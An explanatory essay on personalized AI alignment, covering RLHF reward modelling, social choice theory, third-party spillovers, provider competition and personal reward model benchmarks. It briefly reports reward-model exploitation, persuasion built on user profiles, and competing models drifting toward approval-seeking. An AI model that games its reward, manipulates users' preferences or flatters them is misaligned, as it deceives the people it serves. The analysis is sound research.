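# Personalized AI alignment and the conflicts it shifts onto third parties

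## Why do people's preferences conflict when one AI model serves them all?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want within the limits people set. Chatbot developers mostly do this by having people compare many thousands of pairs of answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer. Everyone then uses the same model, but people want different things, so a person or a formula determines whose preferences shape its behaviour.

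Personalized alignment is the proposal to adapt an AI's behaviour to each user's own preferences or values instead of a pooled standard. Such an assistant would learn that one user wants two-line replies and another wants every step explained, and would respond to each accordingly. But an assistant's output also affects third parties, meaning people other than the user it serves. If a user has an assistant write a memo to a colleague, the colleague, who may well use an assistant too, is a third party. A spillover, which economists call an externality, is an effect on a third party that the user does not bear and the third party did not agree to. If the user likes five-page memos, the half hour the colleague loses reading one is a spillover.

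### From people's choices to a trained model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces it to two papers. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained software agents without writing down a reward for them, and in 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues set out the full sequence of steps for language models. The method uses comparisons because most people can say which of two paragraphs they prefer, but hardly anyone can put a meaningful number on a single paragraph.

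The developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text and has practised on a small set of good example answers. For a given prompt, the model writes two answers, and a rater (usually called an annotator) picks the better one. The developer collects a large number of these choices and fits a reward model to them, which is a second model that gives any answer a score. The usual recipe for the fit is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ to the gap between their scores:

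$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either one. When the scores differ by 1, raters pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, about 88%.

Finally the developer trains the chatbot to score highly, with a penalty for straying from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

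Here $\pi$ is the chatbot under training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting version, and KL measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the starting version's. Rawat notes that without this penalty, training exploits the reward model's mistakes and produces degenerate text that scores well. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder toward high scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but they still fit everyone's choices with one model, so the problem described next also applies to them.

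When the choices come from many people, the result is a pooled reward model. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of one shared truth. If the annotators want different things, fitting the reward model aggregates their preferences into one ranking or decision instead of measuring a shared truth. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to aggregate preferences.

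### Is the disagreement real?

Some of the apparent conflict between people's preferences is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that less consistent annotators also rated content as less harmful on average, with a correlation of −0.65. A few inconsistent raters can therefore lower a harm score without anyone holding a distinctive view about harm, and that should not be mistaken for a clash of values.

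Noise does not explain all of the disagreement in people's preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites the PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries gave feedback on AI models, as evidence that such preferences are subjective and depend on context. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the verdicts of two pools of raters on the same items and finds that 29.8% of the verdicts reverse from one pool to the other, while the resulting ranking of AI models stays the same under four of five scoring conventions. Some of those reversals are probably due to chance, since a majority among a few raters flips easily. Even so, a stable average ranking can hide disagreement on more than a quarter of the cases.

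Even when a minority of annotators clearly wants something different, it is not obvious what a developer should do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that the answer depends on the annotators' role. If they merely extend the designers' judgement, a dissenting minority gives no special reason to change anything. If they speak with the authority of the public, or provide evidence about what some population thinks, there may be good reason to give the minority extra weight.

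### Sixty who want it blunt and forty who want caveats

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a simple case in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with nuanced caveats. If 100 users split the same way and each is consistent, their preferences contain no noise.

The blunt answer wins 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit scores it higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, a small gap. Training then multiplies the odds of a blunt answer by $e^{0.41\beta}$, or $1.5^{\beta}$. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, it becomes blunt 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$, about 88% at $\beta = 5$, and about 98% at $\beta = 10$. With hard enough training, the 40% of users who wanted caveats almost never see one. Halpern and colleagues describe the general effect, which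 researchers call preference collapse, in which small gaps in the reward model can shift a great deal of probability and amplify majority views.

Another option is a compromise, a blunt answer with a one-line caveat. We will assume that we can measure how much each user values each answer on a common scale from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| The model always gives | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Average of all 100 | Worse-off group |
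|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blunt answer | 8 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| A one-line caveat | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Full caveats | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 4 |

The blunt model wins under majority rule, since it beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40. The model with full caveats has the highest average, because the forty care much more than the sixty do. A developer who wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible will build the model with the one-line caveat. These three rules are all defensible, but they produce three different chatbots from the same hundred people, and none of the chatbots is neutral.

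To protect the worst-off group, *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a single model to maximize the reward of whichever group gets the least. The method ignores group size, so four people with the same tastes would influence the model as much as forty would. The result also depends heavily on who defines the groups.

Gârbacea writes that a model trained on averaged preferences will favor directness. That is right if averaging means averaging votes, which is roughly what the training does, but wrong if it means averaging how much people benefit, as the table shows. This difference seriously limits the whole method, because a comparison records which answer a person chose but not how much they cared. Suppose the forty had milder preferences and scored the three models 5, 6 and 7. They would still make the same choices between any two answers, but the blunt model would now have the best average, at 6.8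 against 6.0 and 5.2. Real raters are less predictable than this, and how often they waver carries some information about strength of feeling, but Halpern and colleagues show that pooled comparisons still cannot reliably identify the answer with the highest average benefit, even when there are only two answers. An even split might mean that nobody cares much or that two camps care intensely. Under fairly mild assumptions, asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one would be enough to tell these cases apart.

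With unlimited data and the freedom to give each answer any score, the Bradley–Terry training used in ordinary RLHF ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often an answer wins against a randomly chosen rival. In the table, the blunt answer ranks first because it wins 60% of its comparisons. If the forty instead like the one-line caveat best, full caveats second and the blunt answer least, the one-line caveat beats full caveats unanimously and loses to the blunt answer 40 to 60. It then wins 70% of its comparisons on average, while the blunt answer stays at 60%. The reward model therefore ranks the one-line caveat first, even though 60 of the 100 users prefer the blunt answer to it.

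Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before they fit the reward model. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. The blunt answer wins both of its contests and comes out first again. The outcome changes because of a preprocessing step, even though nobody's preferences have changed. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) make the same point in *Differential Voting* about the loss function, the formula that training minimizes, and design several so that a developer can choose the voting rule on purpose.

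The Borda rule rewards widely acceptable answers, which has the advantage of keeping a narrow majority from imposing an answer that everyone else hates. Critics complain that it favours bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the rule can dilute the preference of a large group that feels strongly, and can also eliminate a rare but important preference.

### Arrow's theorem

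The best-known reason to doubt that a cleverer rule would avoid these conflicts is a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 asked which procedures can turn people's rankings of some options into one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with an example of three voters. One ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each voter's ranking is coherent, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle.

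Arrow showed that the trouble goes far beyond majority voting. He asked for a procedure that

- handles any rankings people might have,
- always delivers a proper ranking with no circles,
- puts one option above another whenever everyone does,
- does not simply copy one person's ranking, and
- ranks any two options by looking only at how people rank those two.

No procedure meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. The Borda score violates the last one, independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example where the one-line caveat wins, removing the full-caveats answer, which nobody ranked first, makes the blunt answer beat the one-line caveat 60 to 40. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, explains that Borda avoids the theorem by keeping the other conditions and meeting only a weaker version of independence, which allows the distance between two options in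 each person's ranking to count.

Arrow's theorem does not prove that RLHF is impossible, because the two problems differ. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares them. Arrow's voters rank every option on a short, fixed list, while annotators see a few samples from an unlimited number of possible answers, and each answer reaches only a few annotators. An election has to produce a winner or a ranking, whereas a reward model has to score text that no one has seen yet. Arrow also allowed only rankings as input, because he thought it made no sense to add up different people's satisfaction. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to include how strongly people feel, which allows other procedures, such as averaging the numbers in the table above. But averaging requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings, which Arrow rejected and RLHF does not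 measure.

So Arrow's theorem carries over by analogy. Gârbacea uses it only as "conceptual motivation" for the idea that every way of combining differing preferences involves value judgements. That seems the right weight to give it, and the argument doesn't need the theorem. With only two answers to choose from, majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, and the forty still get an assistant that doesn't suit them.

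A few of his worries have close parallels in reward modelling. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it cannot represent a circle like the one above and has to misrepresent at least one of the preferences in it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that, for preferences in general, the probability of such a circle approaches certainty as the pool of annotators grows. This is a mathematical result, not a count of circles in real feedback. Circles do not arise if people's tastes all lie along one line, say from blunt to cautious, and each person likes answers less the further those answers are from a favourite point. One proposed remedy, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the scores and trains the model to do at least as well as any rival in head-to-head comparisons. Faced with a perfect three-way circle, it would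 give each answer a third of the time.

Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees which is better. This failure has no counterpart in ordinary voting. The scores of all answers depend on the same parameters, so fitting the many other comparisons can make the model get the unanimous one wrong. The proof uses a simplified reward model and a specially built example, so it does not show how often this happens in practice.

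Methods such as Constitutional AI replace the annotators with a model that judges answers against a list of written principles. Somebody still has to decide which principles go on the list and what to do when they conflict.

### Giving up on one model

If no single reward model suits everyone, developers can train several. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort annotators into groups and fit a reward model to each, and others that keep a small collection of reward models whose combined outputs match the split in the population's preferences. A system can then show the user several answers, draft a compromise, choose the model that best fits the user, or pick a model at random each time, so that over many conversations it follows a minority's preferences roughly in proportion to the minority's size.

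Personalized alignment does this for individuals, giving each user their own reward model or part of one. In the example, the sixty would get blunt answers and the forty would get caveats, so neither group would be outvoted. Gârbacea calls this a "genuine Pareto improvement", meaning that some people gain and no one loses. That holds as long as each of the hundred is affected only by the answers to their own questions.

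## Does a separate reward model for each user remove the conflict?

It does if each assistant affects only its own user. Under that condition the proof takes a few lines.

Write $y_i$ for everything that user $i$'s assistant does, and $u_i$ for user $i$'s welfare. An outcome for $n$ users is a list $(y_1, \dots, y_n)$ with one entry for each of them. In principle $u_i$ could depend on the whole list. Suppose that it depends only on the user's own entry, a property that economists call separability, and let $y_i^*$ be user $i$'s favourite, the entry that gives them the highest welfare. Then for any other list,

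$$u_i(y_i^*) \ge u_i(y_i) \quad \text{for every user } i.$$

Each of these $n$ inequalities follows from the definition of a favourite. Together they mean that switching from the list of favourites to any other list makes no user better off, and makes at least one worse off unless the two lists are equally good for everyone. Under the Pareto principle in its usual strong form, an outcome is better for society if someone gains and nobody loses. So every rule that respects the principle puts the list of favourites at the top.

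The strong form matters a little because the weaker version covers only cases where everybody gains. A rule that consulted only user 1 would satisfy the weaker version, though hardly anyone would defend that rule for a chatbot. It would rate the list of favourites no higher than a list that pleased only user 1.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here, because it concerns procedures that must handle any rankings people might have. Separability excludes most of those rankings, since each user cares only about their own entry in a list. Users still disagree about lists lower in their rankings. User 1 would rather get a good answer while user 2 gets a poor one than the reverse, and user 2 prefers the opposite. But nobody needs to settle that disagreement as long as everyone can have their favourite.

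In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) summarize everything a deployed model does to people in one vector, its impact $\psi$. They write person $n$'s welfare as $\theta_n \cdot \psi$, where $\theta_n$ records what that person cares about. A developer with one model for everybody picks the $\psi$ that maximizes $\sum_n w_n\, \theta_n \cdot \psi$, so the choice depends on the weights $w_n$, which set how much each person counts. If each person has a separate model that affects nobody else, the sum becomes $\sum_n w_n\, \theta_n \cdot \psi_n$, and the developer can maximize each term separately. Any positive weights then give the same result.

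### The sixty and the forty again

In the earlier example, 60 users want blunt answers and 40 want caveats. With personal models, the 60 get blunt answers, worth 8 to each of them, and the 40 get full caveats, worth 10 to each. The average is 8.8, compared with 6.4 for the best single model. The worse-off group gets 8, compared with at most 6 under any single model. Nobody would vote for any of the single models over this arrangement. Majority rule, maximizing the average and protecting the worst-off each led to a different single model, but all three now lead to personal models.

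The developer also needs to know less to give each user a separate model. When the forty had milder preferences, the single model with the best average changed. The personal arrangement stays the same, and averages 7.6 against 6.8 for the best single model. Comparisons don't show how much people care, but that doesn't matter here because the developer can find one person's favourite without comparing the strength of different people's feelings.

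*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. When preferences are evenly split like this, a pooled reward model scores the two answers about the same, so training favors neither. A separate reward model for each user scores that user's preferred answer clearly higher.

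### What has to be true

The proof uses three assumptions.

- **No effects across users.** What one user's assistant does leaves everyone else exactly where they were. The user who sends a colleague a five-page memo breaks this.
- **No preferences about other users.** Nobody minds what other people's assistants do for them. Someone who thinks chatbots should never give anyone blunt medical advice breaks this, even if they never see the advice.
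- **No shared costs.** Each user can have their favourite whatever the others have.

The last one fails more easily than it might seem. Suppose answers with full caveats use so much computing power that the developer can provide them for only 20 of the 40. To choose which 20, the developer has to settle disagreements lower down the list that nobody needed to settle before.

The assumptions cannot hold in some uses of AI. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that alignment becomes a problem of social choice once a system's decisions affect more than one person, and they test their methods on preferences about kidney allocation and food donations as well as chatbot answers. If two patients need the same kidney, giving each a personal reward model does not remove the conflict, because only one of them can receive it.

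### Gârbacea's case for personal models

The fullest defence of personal models so far is Gârbacea's position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Her claim of a "genuine Pareto improvement" concerns things like technical depth, formality and detail, and she cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalized systems on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports a similar pattern for values. Its method conditions a model on a profile of what a person values. This improved alignment for all value priorities, including those hardest to steer towards, although some were still less well served than others. The result is consistent with a Pareto improvement among users, in which some gain more than others but nobody loses. Both results concern how well an assistant suits its own user, so they can't show whether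 anyone else lost.

Gârbacea answers six objections. Several are practical:

- **Current chatbots are good enough.** People who have never used a personalized assistant have nothing to compare theirs with, she replies, and average satisfaction hides the users whom the majority's chatbot serves badly. This is fair, though it doesn't tell us how big the gains are.
- **Personal models cost too much.** Developers can store a small set of parameters for each user on top of one shared model, and one system, S-LoRA, serves thousands of such sets from a single graphics processor. She grants that memory limits and new users without any history remain problems. If she is right about cost, the assumption of no shared costs is roughly true.
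- **Preferences are too unstable to learn.** Some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and others, such as tolerance for risk, ought to change with the situation. She concludes that developers need better models of preferences.
- **Capability should come first.** Personal parameters add little overhead, and for many users a model that misjudges their level of expertise is performing badly whatever its benchmark scores.

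Manipulation is a harder objection. A system that knows a user's values, biases and emotional weak spots could write unusually persuasive content for that user and, over time, shift their preferences in ways that make money for its owner. Gârbacea replies that pooled models influence people too, by making them more alike. She cites a study in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after prolonged use of AI models. But that doesn't show that personal models would influence people less, or that safeguards would work. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* is more pessimistic. It says that its method could also be used for persuasion, and that no change to the method can remove this potential because it is inseparable from the ability to personalize.

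The objection also bears on the proof, which takes each user's welfare function as fixed. If we measure welfare by how well an assistant satisfies its user's preferences, the assistant can score higher by changing those preferences. The inequality still holds, but it then gives little reason to prefer a separate reward model for each user.

### Her table of limits

The remaining objection is that shared behaviour makes accountability possible. If billions of assistants all behave differently, auditors and regulators can't hold them to a common standard. Gârbacea calls this a false dichotomy and proposes "bounded personalization", in which an assistant adapts its style and emphasis but keeps the same commitments to accuracy and safety for everyone. She sorts behaviour into three groups:

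| | Examples | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly appropriate to personalize | Style, tone, verbosity, format, level of expertise, language register | The effects fall mainly on the user |
| Personalize only with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people, emotionally charged situations | It could reinforce harmful patterns, so users need transparency, control and a way to contest what the system has learned |
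| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, misinformation, content that harms third parties | The effects fall on others, whatever the user prefers |

This turns the separability assumption into a policy. The developer personalizes only behaviour that affects no one but the user, and the Pareto improvement there follows from the proof above. I think this position is sound, but it is narrower than the paper's title, which calls for personalized "rather than" aggregated preferences. Accuracy, safety and harm are still governed by a common standard, which people who disagree about those things have to agree on. Gârbacea would set that standard through transparent deliberation and processes that people can contest, much as legal systems do.

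The table also sorts behaviour by features of the text, but the effects depend on who reads it. The table lists verbosity as safe, which is right when the user is the only reader. In the five-page memo, the same setting takes up half an hour of a colleague's time. A user who asks for a flattering falsehood about their own poetry may harm nobody else, yet the table lists accuracy as a feature that must stay universal.

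Some effects appear only when many people personalize at once. Gârbacea warns that if everyone's assistant filters the news to suit them, citizens may lose the common knowledge that public debate depends on. No single user's assistant does noticeable damage, and each user may be happy with theirs. Halpern and colleagues also note calls to limit personalization because it can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. Gârbacea proposes satisfying users' preferences while requiring that they see diverse viewpoints, and she points out that many users would want this for themselves. Users who don't want it lose something for the sake of everyone else, so the requirement is no longer a Pareto improvement.

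### Would companies supply what users want?

The separability argument identifies the best outcome but doesn't establish whether anyone would provide it. The companies that build assistants have their own aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical assistant sponsored by a drug maker. The assistant would help doctors treat patients well, other things being equal, but would also favour the sponsor's products. The paper shows that competition between differently biased providers can protect a single user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to many users who want different things.

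Their game runs in this order:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule for each user, which fixes how its AI model replies at every point in a conversation. This stands for training and releasing a model, which is too slow and costly to redo for every chat.
2. Each user looks at the rules on offer to them, picks one provider, and decides how to converse and how to act on what they learn.
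3. Chance settles the state of the world, such as which of two drugs works. Providers and users each see some evidence about it.
4. Users talk to their chosen assistants and act.

A user's payoff depends on their own action and the state of the world. A provider's payoff depends on the state and on what all the users do, for example how many doctors prescribe its drug.

The theorem needs a condition called Weak Market Alignment. Write $a_i$ for user $i$'s action and $s$ for the state of the world. Each provider $j$'s payoff has to split into separate parts, one for each user, and each user's payoff has to be a weighted sum of the providers' parts for that user, with no negative weights:

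$$V_j = \sum_i \lambda_{j,i}\, F_{j,i}(a_i, s) + c_j, \qquad u_i(a_i, s) = \sum_j w_{j,i}\, F_{j,i}(a_i, s) + c_i$$

Both equations need to hold only approximately, with errors of at most $\varepsilon_P$ for providers and $\varepsilon_U$ for users. No provider has to share any user's goals, but the providers' biases have to cancel out.

In an invented example, a doctor gets a reward of 6 if she prescribes the drug that works and 0 otherwise. Companies A and B each get the same reward as the doctor, plus 10 whenever she prescribes that company's drug.

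| | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Companies' average, minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A works, she prescribes A | 6 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| A works, she prescribes B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B works, she prescribes A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B works, she prescribes B | 6 | 6 | 16 | 6 |

Each company would rather sell its own drug than have the patient get the right one. But the last column matches the doctor's payoffs exactly, so the condition holds.

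Now suppose that each drug works half the time and both assistants always recommend A. The doctor averages 3, company A averages 13 and company B averages 3. If B makes its assistant honest, the doctor moves to B and averages 6, and B's average rises to 11. So B will do it, and both assistants can't go on recommending A. The general proof works the same way. When a user does worse than they would with an honest assistant, the weighted average of the companies' gains from offering one equals the user's gain. That gain is positive, so at least one company profits by offering an honest assistant. Personalization matters because a company can change its rule for this one user without changing its dealings with anyone else.

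The theorem is that in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider can gain by changing its own rules, user $i$ gets at least

$$u_i^{\text{best}} - 2\varepsilon_U - 2\varepsilon_P\,\mu_i, \qquad \mu_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{j,i}}{\lambda_{j,i}}.$$

Here $u_i^{\text{best}}$ is what the user would get from a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all the providers in question know. The guarantee doesn't cover knowledge that only one company has. But only some of the providers need to meet the condition, and the result still holds if others enter the market.

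### What happens without personalization

If each provider must use one rule for everybody, as with a model that anyone can download, the same condition no longer protects users. Collina and colleagues prove this with an example of two providers and two users. With illustrative numbers, there are 20 equally likely states. A user gets 1 for naming the right state and 0.1 for declining to answer, so a user who knows nothing declines, because a guess scores only 0.05 on average. Provider 1 gets ¼ if user 1 names the state and ¾ if user 2 declines. Provider 2 has the opposite interests.

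If neither provider reveals the state, both users decline and each provider gets ¾. If one provider reveals it, both users learn it and that provider's payoff drops to ¼. So neither provider reveals the state, and each user gets 0.1, whereas an honest assistant would have given them 1.

With personal rules, provider 1 can tell user 1 and nobody else, which raises its payoff from ¾ to 1. Provider 2 has the same reason to tell user 2. Each user then gets 1 and each provider gets ¼, which is less than the providers would get if both stayed silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, in which competing firms that can charge each customer a different price drive their own prices down to cost.

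Providers with a single rule can still serve users well under a stricter condition, Strong Market Alignment, which requires each provider's payoff to be a weighted sum of the users' payoffs. If providers can also reveal everything they know, every user does about as well as the benchmark. If they can't, a provider can use its first message to ask who the user is and adapt its later messages to the answer, which restores personalization but takes one round of conversation.

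### How far the theorem reaches

Collina and colleagues tested whether the conditions are plausible using public-opinion surveys from 2017 and 2021, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Weighted combinations of models matched each group's answers better than the best single model did, and the match improved as they added models. The fitting error was 30–40% larger for the strict condition than for the weak one. Some groups were harder to match than others, and among political groups the very conservative were the hardest. However, these are average errors, while the theorem requires a limit on the worst error, and the models in the data were not competing for users. The results therefore suggest that the weak condition is reasonable but do not confirm it.

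The theorem also assumes that users judge the available assistants correctly and use them as well as possible. Collina and colleagues conceded in 2025 that this kind of assumption is computationally implausible. If users instead pick the assistant that pleases them over the one that serves them, competition rewards pleasing them. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) gives a reason to worry about this, reporting that language models competing for audiences became more successful but less aligned by adopting strategies that win approval or engagement.

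The payoffs matter most for the conflict between users. Each user's payoff depends on that user's own action and the state of the world, and Collina and colleagues note that it does not depend on what other users do. Other people's actions can't affect it through the state either, since chance settles the state regardless of what anyone does. The game therefore assumes separability from the start. The theorem shows that self-interested companies can end up supplying each user's favourite, or something close to it, but it doesn't show whether those favourites are compatible with one another.

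The same assumption explains another of the paper's results. When each user has a personal rule, a new user whose preferences break the alignment condition leaves everyone else's guarantee intact. With a single rule for everybody, a newcomer the provider would rather keep uninformed can lead the provider to tell users nothing, and in the paper's example an existing user's payoff falls from 1 to ⅔. Personal rules protect existing users from changes in what a provider tells them, but not from what the newcomer then does.

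Suppose a seller wants to know the most that a particular buyer would pay. If providers take a cut of each sale, their payoffs rise and fall with the seller's, and the condition holds for the seller. In equilibrium the seller gets nearly the best estimate that the providers' shared information allows, and the buyer pays more. The game leaves out the buyer's loss because each person's payoff in it depends only on their own action. Competition also discourages restraint, since a provider that withheld the estimate would lose the seller to one that supplied it. If every provider lost money when the seller charged the buyer more, the condition would fail, and the theorem would no longer guarantee the seller anything.

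## How is a personal reward model trained, and whom does its data leave out?

A developer has to estimate a user's favourite answer from the user's choices between answers, and most users make few such choices. Advocates of personal models assume that each assistant can already identify its user's favourite.

Each training record contains a prompt, the answer the user chose, the answer the user rejected, and a label that identifies the user. Personal reward models use this label, which pooled training ignores, and they differ mainly in how much one user's choices can affect another user's scores.

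### Four designs

The simplest design fits a separate reward model to each user's choices, with the same Bradley–Terry formula as pooled training. This is hard to improve on when each user supplies plenty of data, because other people's tastes don't affect the model, but it can fail completely when data is scarce. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) compared separate models with a pooled one on personalized writing tasks. The separate models predicted slightly better on average, with a correlation of 0.43 against 0.40. But for 25% of users, the separate model gave almost every answer the same score, which made it useless. The pooled model did not fail this way for any user.

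Another design trains one model for everybody and gives it a user embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the user and that the model reads along with the text. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, build the embedding from two parts, $e_u = e_0 + o_u$. Everyone shares $e_0$, and $o_u$ is the user's own offset. Training adjusts the model, $e_0$ and all the offsets together, and counts each comparison twice:

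$$\min\; -\left[\alpha \log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid u) + (1-\alpha)\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid u_0)\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is the chosen answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $u_0$ means the user is unknown to the model. At $\alpha = 1$ only the personal term counts. Li and colleagues trained on 23,292 choices that ten annotators made between summaries of Reddit posts. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the model predicted 61.7% of those annotators' choices on new pairs, compared with 60.3% for a pooled model. With the personal term alone, accuracy was 58.6%, so the common term kept the model from overfitting to individual annotators. The gain over pooling is small, and accuracy varied by several points between annotators.

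A developer with too little data to train a model for each person can sort users into clusters and fit a model to each cluster. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in cluster size. Bigger clusters give each model more data, so its scores depend less on chance, but they also group people with different preferences, so the scores are somewhat wrong for each of them. Li and colleagues' version represents each user as a weighted mix of five shared clusters. At best it predicted 59.7% of choices, slightly worse than pooling all users' data.

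### PAL and the user's ideal point

PAL, a method by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, also describes each user as a mix, but a mix of places on a map. The system learns a function $f$ that puts similar answers close together. Each user $i$ has an ideal point $a_i$, and the closer an answer is to it, the better the user likes the answer:

$$P_i(y \succ y') = h\!\left(\lVert f(y') - f(a_i)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(y) - f(a_i)\rVert^2\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_{k} w_{i,k}\, p_k$$

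The function $h$ turns the difference between two squared distances into a probability and can be the same S-shaped curve as in Bradley–Terry. The $p_k$ are a few prototypes, or typical ideal points, that all users share. A user's weights $w_{i,k}$ are never negative and add up to 1. PAL learns the map and the prototypes from everyone's choices, so it has to learn only the weights from each user's own choices.

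Suppose the map is a single line, with a blunt answer at 0, a one-line caveat at 1, full caveats at 2, and a prototype at each end. (The real map has many dimensions and also takes the prompt into account.) A new user compares the one-line caveat with full caveats several times and picks each about half the time. The user's ideal point must then be equally far from both, at 1.5, which means a weight of 0.75 on the prototype at 2.

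PAL can now predict how this user would choose between full caveats and a blunt answer, a choice the user has never made. The squared distance from the user's ideal point is $1.5^2 = 2.25$ for the blunt answer and $0.5^2 = 0.25$ for full caveats. The difference is 2, so PAL predicts that the user will pick full caveats about 88% of the time. A separate model trained on the same few choices would have no information about blunt answers.

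Chen and colleagues tested PAL on the Reddit summaries with simulated preferences, in which a majority liked longer summaries and a minority liked shorter ones. Their strongest version, which compares directions on the map instead of distances, predicted 92.8% of the choices of users in the training data and 91.6% of the choices of new users after ten comparisons each. A version of Li and colleagues' method predicted 91.0% and 55.3%, respectively. But length is about the simplest possible preference, and two prototypes were enough to describe it. I expect PAL to be much less accurate on preferences about politics or religion.

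### Eight methods on three datasets

The broadest comparison of these designs comes from Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. They tested eight methods, two of which ignore the user: an existing reward model left as it was, and a pooled model. The six personal methods were

- separate models,
- a "conditional" model that reads the user's ID in front of the prompt,
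- Li and colleagues' embeddings,
- variational preference learning, which compresses a user's choices into a few hidden variables,
- retrieval, which shows a language model the user's choices on the three most similar prompts, and
- group preference optimization, which trains an add-on to pick up a new user's preferences from a few examples.

The table gives the share of choices that three of the methods predicted correctly with the most training data. Guessing would score 50%.

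| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pooled | Separate | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated, with opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style | 100% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real annotators | 49% | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated, each based on an existing reward model | 87% | 74% | 86% | 88% |

Embeddings beat separate models by two to six points, reported in the paper's introduction and conclusion as a gain of "up to 6%". Personalization helps most where users disagree most, and P-SOUPS is built so that its users disagree about nearly everything. For the real annotators, separate models did slightly worse than pooling.

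Sharing data between users doesn't always help. With 1,000 training samples on P-SOUPS, embeddings scored 55% and separate models 74%, probably because the choices of people with opposing tastes are misleading. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found the reverse. Separate models performed poorly, and with fewer than ten answers per user, a shared structure improved on pooling by 10–15%. The amount of data may explain much of the difference. Dong and colleagues' datasets hold thousands of comparisons per user, more than almost any chatbot user will ever provide. When Dong's team gave the methods only 30 to 300 pairs from each new user, group preference optimization reached 83–85%, close to a separate model with full data, while the alternatives scored 71–75%.

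One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, which is worse than guessing. Embeddings raised that to 57%, and a separate model to 71%. So the method with the best average accuracy predicted this user's choices less well than the simplest method, the separate model.

### What happened to safety

Dong and colleagues then tested whether personalization damages a reward model's existing abilities. They took a model already trained for safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and scored it on *RewardBench* (2024), a standard test for reward models. Each test item has a prompt and two answers, and the model passes if it scores the better answer higher.

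The safety section mostly pairs a refusal with dangerous or offensive text. It also includes harmless requests that contain alarming words, where refusing is the mistake. The reasoning section pairs correct computer code or mathematics with faulty versions. Before the extra training, the model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning. These are the scores afterwards:

| Extra training on | Safety, pooled | Safety, separate | Reasoning, pooled | Reasoning, separate |
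|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |
| Reddit summaries | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |
| Personal-LLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |

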